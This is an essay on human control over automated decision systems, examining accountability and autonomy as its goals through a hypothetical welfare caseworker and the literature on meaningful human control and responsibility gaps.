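# Accountability and Autonomy as Goals of Human Control over Automated Decisions

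## Human control over automated decisions and its two goals

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or shapes those decisions so strongly that the person who signs off on them has little left to decide. Banks use such systems to score borrowers, welfare agencies to grant or refuse benefits, and border police to choose which travellers to search. The software can range from a simple checklist to an opaque deep neural network. Human control over it means, loosely, that some person can determine, change or stop what it does to someone else.

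Lawmakers favor human control over automated decisions. In *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article on how law already governs mixed human and machine decisions, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) cite researcher Ben Green's compilation of over forty policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. They also criticize policymakers for rarely stating what the human overseer is there to do.

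Two goals are often given for human control over automated decisions. The first is accountability, which means that someone must answer for a decision that violates a person's rights. The second is autonomy, which means that people should continue to govern their own lives, judgements and institutions. The two are easy to confuse because a person with real control over a decision seems to serve both.

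### Where the person can stand

Human control is usually described by a person's position relative to the decision loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person in the loop as approving each decision, a person on the loop as monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and a person over the loop as setting objectives and reviewing aggregate results. Authors disagree on how to separate these roles. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as anyone who takes part in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm, which includes many people whom others would place on the loop.

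Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, drop the spatial picture and ask a causal question: would the process still produce a decision if the person contributed nothing? If it would not, the person is a gate, and they reserve the term "human in the loop" for this role. If the decision goes through by default and the person can only prevent, change or override it, she is a switch, or a human on the loop. The two can look almost identical on a screen. A program that acts only after someone approves has a gate, while one that gives someone thirty seconds to veto has a switch, because the decision stands if that person doesn't respond.

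A person can decide each case, or monitor the cases with the power to intervene. She can also set the rules beforehand, for instance by listing kinds of applications that the software may never refuse, and then leave individual cases alone. Baum and Laux count setting the rules as control, rather than just design, only if she can revise them after seeing how the system behaves.

Appeals are harder to classify. Crootof and colleagues think a system is arguably still human-in-the-loop if a human reviews an automated decision immediately, before it takes effect. Baum and Laux also look at whether the reviewer can act before the output takes effect, and they treat later review as a correction of the system's future behaviour. An ordinary appeal falls between these two kinds of review because it can reverse the decision itself, but perhaps only after the applicant has gone months without the money.

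Each position has drawbacks. Approval of every decision is the strongest form of control and the slowest. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, it becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high, while a person who reviews only aggregates sees individual harm late. One person can also hold several positions at once. In an example from Baum and Laux, a driver must confirm each lane change and can override the car's choice of route. She cannot intervene in emergency braking as it happens, because it is too fast, but she may be able to adjust its sensitivity in advance.

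Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how widely one defines the loop. Crootof and colleagues give the example of an elevator. If the task is moving the car to the requested floor, an elevator without an operator has no human in the loop, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in it. Defined widely enough, the loop of any system includes the people who designed it, chose its data, bought it and decided where to use it.

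A person can hold any of these positions without doing anything. In the broad sense, an overseer is anyone whose job is to check, approve, override or stop the system's outputs, even if she does that job badly or has no means of doing it. Baum and Laux use the word more narrowly, so that an approver who clicks through every case is in the loop but is not an overseer. In *Liable, but Not in Control*, Wagner (2019) coined the term "quasi-automation" for a formally human process in which the person only rubber-stamps the machine's output. The paper's three cases are self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger records, and content moderation on social media. By contrast, "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, means control substantial enough to justify holding humans responsible for what a system does. EU law uses the term "human oversight" for measures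 that let people monitor, interpret, override or stop a system.

### A wrongly refused application

In a hypothetical welfare agency, an automated system assesses each application and recommends granting or refusing it. It recommends refusal in 30% of cases. A caseworker must sign each decision before it takes effect. She reviews 60 files in a 450-minute working day, or one every 7.5 minutes, and overrides the recommendation in 2% of cases. One applicant is entitled to the benefit, but the system recommends refusal, the caseworker signs, and he does not receive it.

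On an average day, 18 of her 60 files arrive with advice to refuse, and she departs from the advice 1.2 times, or about six times in a five-day week. That rate alone is very little evidence of how well she checks the advice. If the advice is wrong in 2% of cases, she does the job perfectly by overriding exactly those. But if it is wrong in 10% of cases, six of her files each day contain bad advice, and she misses at least four-fifths of them even if every override is correct.

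In Baum and Laux's terms, she is a gate. Whether she is more than that depends on the kind of questions Wagner et al. (2025) raise about any human in the loop: what options she has, what data she sees, whether she has enough time, and what oversight, accountability and liability attach to her decisions. If her screen shows a score and a button, and the applicant's letter explaining his missing payslip is in another database, 7.5 minutes is enough time to press the button but not to find the mistake.

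### Responsibility, accountability, liability

People use these words interchangeably, and in this office they come apart.

A person or body is responsible for an outcome if others can fairly attribute it to them. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes forward-looking responsibility, a duty to prevent harm, from backward-looking responsibility, which means answering for harm already done. The caseworker has a forward-looking responsibility to catch wrongful refusals. Whether she is also responsible for this refusal depends on whether she had a fair chance of catching it. When a system causes harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

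Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another that can judge the explanation and impose consequences, such as a tribunal or an ombudsman with those powers. A caseworker may feel responsible for the refusal, but nobody is accountable for it unless someone can require her or the agency to explain it.

Liability is the legal duty to bear a penalty or pay compensation, and it can fall on a person who controlled nothing. Abbink and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car did not brake in time and the human operator did not intervene. Only the operator was found liable at trial, although the US transport safety board named the company's weak safety culture as a key cause. Abbink and colleagues also insist that nobody may simply declare that a person was in control in order to have someone to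 hold accountable. The person must have been in control by some independent standard, which signing a refusal letter may not meet.

### Two uses of "autonomy"

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it works with little direct human control. Abbink and colleagues use the term "autonomous capability", which is less likely to mislead. Human autonomy is the capacity of a person or a people to govern themselves by their own reasons and values. Only human autonomy matters for the goals of human control, and greater machine autonomy does not automatically reduce it. For example, a thermostat can run all winter without supervision and without making the household that set it any less self-governing. A crude points formula that a clerk fills in by hand has no independence, but it can still determine how a claimant lives for a year.

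### Someone to answer, or people who govern themselves

Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, an article on EU policy papers, finds both reasons for human control in legal scholarship. One is instrumental: liability law applies to human actors, so there must be a human to hold responsible. The other treats human involvement as indispensable in itself and ties it to democratic legitimacy, though Koulu notes that its defenders do not elaborate on it much. Abbink and colleagues divide the notion of meaningful human control slightly differently, into a moral ideal that combines individual control with moral responsibility and a political ideal of social control over the direction of technology.

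The goal of accountability reflects a fear that people will use automated decisions to evade responsibility. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call it "agency laundering" when people obscure their moral responsibility by letting a technology take some action, so that others no longer demand an account of the bad results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, and denied someone food, with no identifiable person bearing effective responsibility for the denial. The remedy is to keep a person in a position to answer for such decisions. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) calls human oversight a key mechanism for closing responsibility gaps and recommends that designers plan for it from the start.

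For the wrongly refused applicant, accountability would require that someone had the authority, information and time to prevent the refusal, that a record shows what they did, and that an official body can question them and order a remedy. The accountable party might be the caseworker, the manager who set the quota of 60 files, or the agency as a whole.

Autonomy leads to different demands and concerns a different set of people. The agency also refuses applicants who really are ineligible. Those refusals mostly raise no issue of accountability for rights violations, although a correct refusal can still violate a right to a proper procedure. But if it matters that people can take part in the processes that settle their lives, these applicants have the same complaint as the man with the missing payslip. Back payment and an apology would settle much of his claim to accountability, but would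 not address the ineligible applicants' exclusion from the process.

### Whose autonomy

Much disagreement about the autonomy goal arises because people don't specify whether they mean the autonomy of the affected person, the overseer or the public.

Crootof and colleagues describe the argument that automated decisions deny the people they affect the chance to push back, or to define themselves, at moments that matter, and so trap them in how others have defined them. The applicant would want reasons he can understand, a chance to correct his file, and a way to contest the result.

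The overseer's own judgement is also at risk. The subtitle of Wagner's article, "Ensuring Meaningful Human Agency in Automated Decision-Making Systems", concerns people in her position. For the caseworker, self-government would mean reaching a view of the file by her own reasoning and being free to act on it. The freedom to override the system is not enough. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has worked with an intensive-care warning system for so long that she perceives risk in its terms, even when she overrides it. A caseworker who has read a thousand risk scores may be in a similar position.

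The public's concern is who governs the institution. Koulu quotes the philosopher John Danaher, who holds that legitimate procedures "must allow for human participation in and comprehension of" how decisions are made. In the welfare office, this would mean that citizens decide through their legislature who qualifies for the benefit, and can understand and change the criteria the software applies. A threshold that a supplier chose and no elected body saw would not meet this standard, even if the caseworker were wise and the applicant had a generous right of appeal.

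A measure that increases the autonomy of the caseworker, the applicant or the public can leave the other two no better off, or worse off. Wide discretion gives the caseworker room for her own judgement, but it exposes the applicant to her moods and lets her bend a rule that the public made. Software that applies the statute exactly may carry out the public's decision but leave the caseworker nothing to judge. A right of appeal helps the applicant but gives the caseworker no more control over her daily work. Anyone who claims that human control preserves autonomy therefore needs to specify whose autonomy they mean.

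### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

Crootof and colleagues list nine illustrative roles that regulators might have in mind when they require a human, and note that one person often fills several at once. The right-hand column below, which is not part of their list, sorts the roles by accountability and autonomy, using the definitions already given.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Goal it belongs to |
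|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, fit the result to the individual case, counter bias | Accuracy and safety |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Accuracy and safety |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Both: a tribunal can test the reasons, and the affected person can contest them |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as a person | Autonomy of the affected person |
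| Accountability | Bear legal liability, moral responsibility or censure | Accountability |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | Neither by itself |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Neither by itself, though it can buy time for either |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job | Neither directly; it protects the overseer's livelihood |
| Interface | Link the system to the people who use it | Neither by itself |

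Some of these placements are debatable. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whom Crootof and colleagues discuss under the "warm body" heading, argues that meaningful work matters to self-worth and to how communities govern themselves, which would move at least part of that role towards autonomy. The dignitary role can be read strongly, to mean that a human's mere presence shows respect, or more weakly, to mean that the human matters because she can listen, explain and reconsider. Crootof and colleagues suggest the weaker reading may be more palatable. Only the weaker reading is clearly linked to self-government, because a human who silently signs the decision letter gives the applicant no say in the decision.

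The roles require different powers. To correct errors, a person must be able to change the result. To justify a decision, she must understand how the machine reached it, but need not be able to change it. If her role is to take the blame, as what Crootof and colleagues, borrowing a phrase, call a "liability sponge", she may only need to be present, without any power over the decision. A regulator who writes "a human shall review each decision" has not specified which role the reviewer should fill, and may get the one that requires the least power.

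The roles can also conflict. A regulator may keep a person in the loop to protect dignity even though that person makes the system much less accurate, a tradeoff that Crootof and colleagues call debatably worthwhile. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have an incentive to claim that their role is to catch errors. That claim is weakened by what the article calls the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they assume that combining humans and machines yields the best of both, and overlook the new errors that arise in the handover between them.

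### Accuracy and safety as a third rationale

Many arguments for human control are arguments for fewer mistakes. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that, without any human involvement, flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, charged those who failed to reply, and began to seize their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of these determinations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. This was not a controlled experiment, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, but the gap is large. The state later committed to human involvement in every finding of fraud. An error rate of 44% is still terrible, though, and neither figure measures whether anyone answered for the errors or whether the accused had any say.

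Recent writing on oversight often starts from the goal of reducing risk. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone prepared and positioned to monitor a system and intervene so as to reduce risks substantially. Their definition includes neither accountability nor autonomy. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also treats reducing risk as the aim, and cites four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (roughly, knowing what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. It would also be fair to hold someone who met all four responsible, which helps explain why safety and accountability are so often mentioned together. Forward-looking responsibility, the duty to prevent harm, overlaps almost entirely with safety.

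Accountability and autonomy can remain reasons for human control even when a machine decides more accurately than a person. Crootof and colleagues suppose, with open scepticism, a sentencing algorithm that predicts reoffending better than any judge, and say that the dignitary and justificatory value of a human judge might still count in favour of keeping one. Someone who wants the caseworker in the welfare office purely for accuracy should be ready to remove her once the system does better alone. Abbink and colleagues note that, on a consequentialist view, there may even be a duty to replace her. Accountability or autonomy would still be a reason to keep her, but anyone who relies on that reason has to say how many additional wrong refusals they would accept.

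## Human control as a way to keep people responsible

The argument that human control keeps people accountable developed in the debate over autonomous weapons. If a weapon picked its own target and killed civilians, a court might find that no soldier, commander or engineer had done anything it could fairly punish. The stakes are lower in a welfare office, but an applicant who is wrongly refused may also find no one to hold responsible. The caseworker had 7.5 minutes and a recommendation to work from, and the supplier built what the agency ordered, so each has a reasonable excuse.

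### From weapons to welfare offices

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British non-profit that campaigns on weapons. Abbink and colleagues recount that, from 2013, the group circulated papers arguing that international law should require such control over each attack. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits the group with coining the term and mentions the briefings it wrote for diplomats meeting in November 2013 and May 2014.

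Many states welcomed the phrase "meaningful human control", though they had not welcomed calls for an outright ban. Abbink and colleagues think it helped that anyone could understand the phrase, that it left room for some automated functions, and that it spared diplomats from having to define machine autonomy. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported requiring human control over individual attacks, partly because this addressed the accountability gap. The phrase was also vague, partly on purpose. Article 36 (2016) wrote that it had always presented the phrase as an approach.

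Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, tried to give it more content. They start from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. They add that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense. From there they derive four elements of control:

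- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context
- timely human action, with a chance to intervene
- accountability to a certain standard

By this list, the caseworker is not much better off than the soldier at the fire button. She can act in time, but without the applicant's letter she lacks accurate information about the context.

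Roff and Moyes make accountability a part of control, which looks circular if control is supposed to be what makes accountability fair.

Accountability identifies who is responsible after a decision, but it also changes how people act beforehand, because they expect to face consequences. This resolves the circularity. An agency can give its caseworker a reason to take control by telling her in advance what she will have to answer for, but it cannot fairly blame her afterwards unless the other elements were in place.

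*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes applying the idea beyond weapons. It argues that transport accidents, healthcare and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do, and it works through self-driving cars as an example. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) lists further applications, including surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation.

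People may have only a fraction of a second to stop a weapon, and a death is permanent, whereas a civilian body such as a benefit agency has days or weeks to act and can pay money back. The agency therefore has less excuse for leaving people without time to intervene, although later correction can also undo more of the harm.

### The argument in steps

The position comes down to four claims:

1. People whose rights are violated must be able to get a remedy.
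2. A remedy requires someone who can answer for the violation.
3. It is fair to make people answer only for what they could control.
4. So wherever automated decisions can violate rights, some person must keep control over them.

Hardly anyone disputes that rights need remedies. Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, guarantees an effective remedy before a national authority.

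The claim that remedies need someone to answer is more contentious, because the refused applicant might be content just to receive his missing payments. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) explains why people usually want more. Victims want to know whether somebody did wrong, and they want that person condemned or punished if there was no excuse. Fair blame also reinforces shared norms and discourages bad conduct. If everyone who builds or runs a system can legitimately avoid blame, they have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. The public may also look for a scapegoat.

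Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm. Criminal responsibility, however, usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government that names an officer as responsible but gives her none of these treats her unfairly and may also lose in court.

The conclusion that people must keep control holds only if they can. Andreas Matthias, the philosopher who introduced the problem of the responsibility gap in 2004, doubted that people can keep control of machines that learn. He argued that responsibility requires knowledge and control, and that nobody can sufficiently predict or control such machines. He concluded that society must give up either the machines or human responsibility for what they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think society can keep both if it adopts a better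 account of control.

### Control as responsiveness to reasons

They take that account from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who wrote about ordinary human action. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who think a person can be responsible for an action even if prior causes fully explain it. To be responsible, she needs "guidance control", which means that the process that leads to her action must be her own and must be moderately responsive to reasons. A process is moderately responsive if, in a good range of circumstances, a strong reason to act differently would lead her to do so.

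An agoraphobic man who sees a reason to go into the street and help someone, but cannot act on it because of his phobia, lacks responsiveness to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons perfectly well, but the process that produces her decisions is not her own. By contrast, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result, because he chose that method knowing it was random.

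Under compatibilism, people can remain responsible for decisions they delegate to software, whereas someone who thought responsibility depended on a special human power to escape causation might conclude that any such delegation destroys it. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, responsibility depends on how the whole process responds to reasons and how people relate to it. They count the software, the interface and the operators as parts of the process through which humans act, and turn Fischer and Ravizza's requirements into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

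### Tracking

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. To explain "respond", Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which depends on what would happen if the facts were different. They describe an image classifier that seemed very good at telling wolves from huskies because it had learned to detect the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

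For the welfare office, let *E* mean that an applicant is entitled to the benefit. The office tracks entitlement if, across a suitable range of applicants:

- if *E* were true, it would grant the benefit
- if *E* were false, it would refuse

One wrong refusal does not prove that the office fails this test, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a reasonable threshold for reliability. The cause of the error matters more. Suppose the software treats a missing payslip as proof that the applicant is not entitled. This rule may give the right result for most files, and the agency's accuracy figures will look good. But the software is relying on paperwork as the classifier relied on snow, and it will keep refusing entitled people whose employers issue payslips late.

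The caseworker can fix this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that the combination of people and software must respond to reasons, so an office whose software ignores letters can still meet this requirement if she reads and acts on them. The agency could also send every file without a payslip to a separate queue for staff to decide. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot safely handle cyclists.

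The relevant reasons can belong to legislators, designers or managers as well as the operator, and they can be bad reasons. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, a commander seeking a military advantage knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The attack is unlawful, but the weapon is under her control and she is clearly culpable. A minister who ordered software designed to refuse benefits to people entitled to them would likewise control it. Meaningful human control would let the applicant hold someone responsible, but he would still not receive his benefit.

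### Tracing

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Philosophers usually explain tracing with the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because she chose to drink, knowing that she would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning to arrangements with many people and machines.

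It matters that the same person has both kinds of understanding. Suppose the supplier's engineers know the software cannot read letters, but assume the caseworkers read them. A caseworker knows she answers for the refusals she signs, but believes the software has searched every database. Nobody understands both the software and their own responsibility for the refusals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern among programmers and military commanders, and call it a responsibility gap.

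This does not fully excuse the caseworker. A pilot, in their example, should check before flying whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to. Operators in general have a duty to make such checks, and designers have a duty not to make them unduly difficult. The caseworker could have asked which databases the software searches. If nobody at the agency could tell her, responsibility would shift towards the people who bought or built the software.

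### Four responsibility gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who speak of "the" responsibility gap treat at least four problems as one, and that tracking and tracing can help with all of them. The table applies their four gaps to the welfare office, but the judgements in the last column are not theirs.

| Gap | What is missing | In the welfare office | Could human control close it? |
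|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Everyone has a valid excuse for the wrongful refusal | Yes, if someone could have foreseen and prevented the error |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | The caseworker cannot tell the applicant why the system advised refusal | Only if she can understand the grounds |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their actions to a public body | A tribunal asks about a threshold that a contractor chose | Not through the caseworker alone; officials need control over the software |
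| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability and motivation to prevent harm | Nobody thinks it is their job to look for letters | Yes, with suitable training, time and authority |

Control over individual files does least for public accountability, because the caseworker could review every file carefully and still not know why the threshold was set where it is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite research by Zouridis and colleagues on how digital systems move discretion from officials who meet citizens to the IT experts who translate legislation into software and the analysts who handle the data. The work of these experts and analysts is usually less visible to courts and the public, and some of it goes to private firms. Virginia Eubanks has described contractors for US states that could not or would not explain failures in the states' welfare systems.

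Each of these gaps can arise without machine learning. Large bureaucracies already have what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute a little to a harm that no single person can fairly answer for. Replacing the software with more clerks might therefore leave the applicant with the same difficulty.

The concept of a responsibility gap is also disputed. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the existing concept defective and proposes to divide it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Some such division would be useful in practice because different problems need different remedies. The agency needs better records if it cannot find out who changed the threshold, but better records won't fix the problem if it already knows that the caseworker was in charge and she had no power to change anything.

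### Fail-safe and accountability attractor

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini analyze control through the functions it serves in law, and they assign it three roles. In *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, they hold that control over weapons must provide a fail-safe, so that a person can stop a malfunction from leading to an attack on protected people or to excessive collateral damage. Control must also secure the legal conditions for attributing responsibility when a weapon does something unlawful, a role they elsewhere call the "accountability attractor". The third role, as described in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, is to reserve certain decisions for moral agents out of concern for human dignity.

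Abbink and colleagues connect the fail-safe with forward-looking responsibility and the attractor with backward-looking responsibility. The same caseworker could serve both functions, but an agency can easily get one without the other. An engineer who stops a faulty batch of refusals without leaving a record is a useful fail-safe, but a tribunal then has nobody to question about the refusals that got through. A caseworker who only rubber-stamps decisions, which Wagner calls quasi-automation, may attract plenty of blame without being able to prevent anything.

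Blame of that kind does not satisfy Amoroso and Tamburrini's requirement that control establish proper legal grounds for responsibility. Someone must have been able to prevent the harm, whether by overriding a refusal or by changing the software months earlier. This does not settle whether the caseworker must be a person.

### Is it enough to trace the decision to a designer?

Suppose the agency removes the caseworker and lets the software refuse applications on its own. No person then decides the applicant's case. But the official who approved the software understands its limits and knows she will have to answer for it, so the arrangement appears to meet the tracing condition.

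In the equivalent debate about weapons, Asaro and O'Connell insist that a human operator must decide to initiate each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda thinks commanders can retain enough control by following proper targeting procedures before they deploy a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in time or space, but they doubt that existing procedures give commanders the understanding they need. Their account therefore does not support requiring a human in every decision.

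The official is often the better person to hold responsible. If the software refuses everyone without a payslip, she can explain and change the rule, whereas the caseworker could only correct its results one at a time. She also could not excuse herself by saying the software was unpredictable if she knew that when she approved it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say the same of a car company manager who knowingly puts an insufficiently predictable vehicle on the road. They consider it more controversial to extend this to technology developers, who have less power over such decisions.

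But the official can answer only for choosing a process that ignores letters. She cannot say why this applicant's letter was unconvincing, because nobody considered it. If he is entitled to an individual assessment, her explanation amounts to admitting that he did not get one.

The condition that "at least one" person must understand the system is also rather weak. A junior engineer at the supplier might understand the software and feel terrible about its errors, but have no authority to correct them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the needed restriction that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to her ability and authority to control the system. For public accountability, it should also be possible to trace decisions to someone whom a public body can question.

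### Could liability replace the overseer?

A legislature could avoid the search for a responsible person by making the agency strictly liable, meaning it must pay for wrongful refusals even if no one was at fault. This would help considerably when an applicant needs the money for rent, because the applicant would not have to work out whether the caseworker, the manager or the supplier made the mistake.

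Strict liability can also encourage prevention. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year and must pay each of them €500 on top of the missing benefit. Staff who could halve the errors for €100,000 would cut these extra payments from €500,000 to €250,000, so the agency has a financial reason to hire them even if no law requires human oversight. But if only one in ten of these people makes a claim, the same staff would save only €25,000, and the agency would lose money by hiring them.

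Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that deciding who pays does not settle who is responsible or how to prevent the harm. Wealthy organisations may be able to absorb the cost, and a liability scheme cannot penalise risky conduct that causes no provable harm. With liability but no control, the applicant can receive compensation, but nobody has to explain the refusal, admit a mistake or change anything.

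This reply works well against a scheme that only pays compensation, but less well if the agency must also explain itself. A tribunal could question the agency about the refusal and order it to change the software, even though no caseworker had ever seen the file. The organisation would then be accountable in the ordinary sense. But somebody would have to prepare the agency's explanation and carry out the order, and would need to understand the software and have authority over it. Organisational liability therefore does not require a person to oversee individual decisions, but it still depends on human control elsewhere in the agency.

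Nyholm and Lang, writing with a co-author about opaque AI in healthcare, question the claim that people can answer only for what they control. They propose that the relevant people voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for outcomes that are not, strictly speaking, their fault. An agency director could do this by apologising for an error she could not have prevented and promising to put it right. If the caseworker's job depended on accepting responsibility, it would be harder to call her acceptance voluntary. The proposal suggests that fair blame requires control, but that some ways of taking responsibility do not.

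Other philosophers doubt that it always matters when nobody is culpable. Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI with bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts that nobody is culpable for those collapses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that AI has no settled standard of reasonable care and that engineers should not set one alone. The applicant has a further reason to resist the comparison, since existing technology can check a second database.

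### Turning the conditions into design requirements

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an agency to copy into a software contract. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues translate them into four properties. Designers should define the morally significant situations in which the system may operate, and the people and software should have compatible representations of the task. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority. The software's actions should also be explicitly linked to the actions of people who know they are morally responsible.

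One of their examples is a hiring system that scores video interviews by candidates' facial expressions, words and tone of voice. The employer sets the passing score, but neither the employer nor the candidates receive an explanation of how the system calculates the results, so the employer controls the threshold without understanding what the scores measure. In the welfare office, the equivalent fix would be to define which applications the software may assess, show the caseworker which evidence it used, and let her return any file outside those limits.

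Some of the work of keeping people responsible has to happen before anyone uses the system. *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control* (2024), a legal study of military AI, finds the concept still relatively indeterminate and recommends more attention to the stages before deployment, including "compliance by design". Baum and Laux (2026) require that people who set rules in advance be able to revise them in light of the system's behaviour. This condition is useful because without it an official could approve the software once and remain nominally responsible for years.

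In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) tries to bring together the competing interpretations. Calvert reviews work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, derives general principles, and builds a framework that relates parts of a system to people and processes at different distances from the technology. For example, a driver is close to a car's behaviour, while regulators and society influence it from further away. The policies reviewed include Amoroso and Tamburrini's "boxed autonomy", in which a person confines the system to defined limits, and "supervised autonomy", in which people monitor it throughout and intervene when required. A benefit agency could use boxed autonomy for simple applications and supervised autonomy for the rest.

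Calvert also describes an earlier model for automated driving that scores how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. The model would have to be adapted considerably for benefit decisions, and a score would not establish legal responsibility. The scores might still be informative if the caseworker who signs every refusal scored lower than the official who bought the software.

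## Human control as a way to preserve autonomy

Suppose the welfare agency has made someone fully accountable for its decisions. An official understands the software, keeps good records and answers to a tribunal. The refused applicant can still object that a process he could neither follow nor influence has determined how he will live for the next year. Those who defend human control for the sake of autonomy think this objection has force even when the agency has made no mistake.

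### What philosophers mean by autonomy

A person's autonomy depends partly on their motives. In an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, an addict takes a drug while wishing he did not want it. Nobody forces him, but he acts on a desire he rejects, so he is not fully governing himself. Autonomy in this sense means acting on values one endorses.

Autonomy also depends on having real options. Joseph Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive. The man can decide when to eat or whether to scratch his ear, but he has almost no say in how his life goes.

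Other people can also fail to treat someone as self-governing. A doctor who secretly gives a patient the drug he would have chosen anyway doesn't damage his health or his values, but she still wrongs him because the decision was his to make.

An agency's refusal reduces an applicant's options equally whether a caseworker or a program makes the decision. The case for human control must therefore rest mainly on how the agency treats him and on whether he can learn enough about its decisions to plan his life.

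Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, declines to rely on words like "autonomy" and "dignity" until someone defines them. He cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using "dignity" in five different senses. His demand for definitions is fair, and it is easier to meet by considering the applicant, the caseworker and the public separately.

### The applicant as one of a group

Suppose an agency's software has learned from old files that 80% of applicants with a missing payslip and a recent change of address are ineligible, and it refuses an applicant because he has both. Even if the statistic is sound, the agency has decided his application using a fact about other people.

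In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, which requires the decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. A system trained on past cases would fail this requirement because it works by generalising from them. Adding more variables doesn't help much, because the software would still be inferring something about an applicant from other people, even if it compared him with 40 of them instead of 4,000.

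A caseworker can read that a person's employer went bankrupt the week before payday and ask whether that matters, even if no earlier file mentions a bankruptcy.

Caseworkers generalise too. Much of their experience consists of earlier cases, so a caseworker who has seen many forged letters will read the next one with suspicion. If individual justice forbade all generalisation, nobody could provide it. A more modest requirement is that the decision-maker be willing to consider facts showing that the generalisation doesn't apply to a particular person. People can meet this requirement but don't always, and they are less likely to when they have only 7.5 minutes per file.

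The complaint also fits some programs better than others. A program that refuses everyone whose income exceeds a statutory limit applies the same general rule that a conscientious caseworker would, without inferring anything from other applicants.

Courts are particularly committed to considering the individual. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, observes that law has traditionally been credible because it closely approximates the person before it, while the authority of predictive algorithms comes from insights about populations. She considers judges' growing use of these algorithms incompatible with individualised justice. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what an organisation can quantify, which changes the nature of the decision. For example, an agency that wants to know whether a woman is caring for her mother might count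 the nights she is registered at her mother's address. The decision then no longer takes into account the woman's own description of her situation, which would have been quite different.

### A hearing, and the ability to plan

A person who has a hearing can try to change the result. Huq retells data scientist Cathy O'Neil's account of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check using data from the web wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

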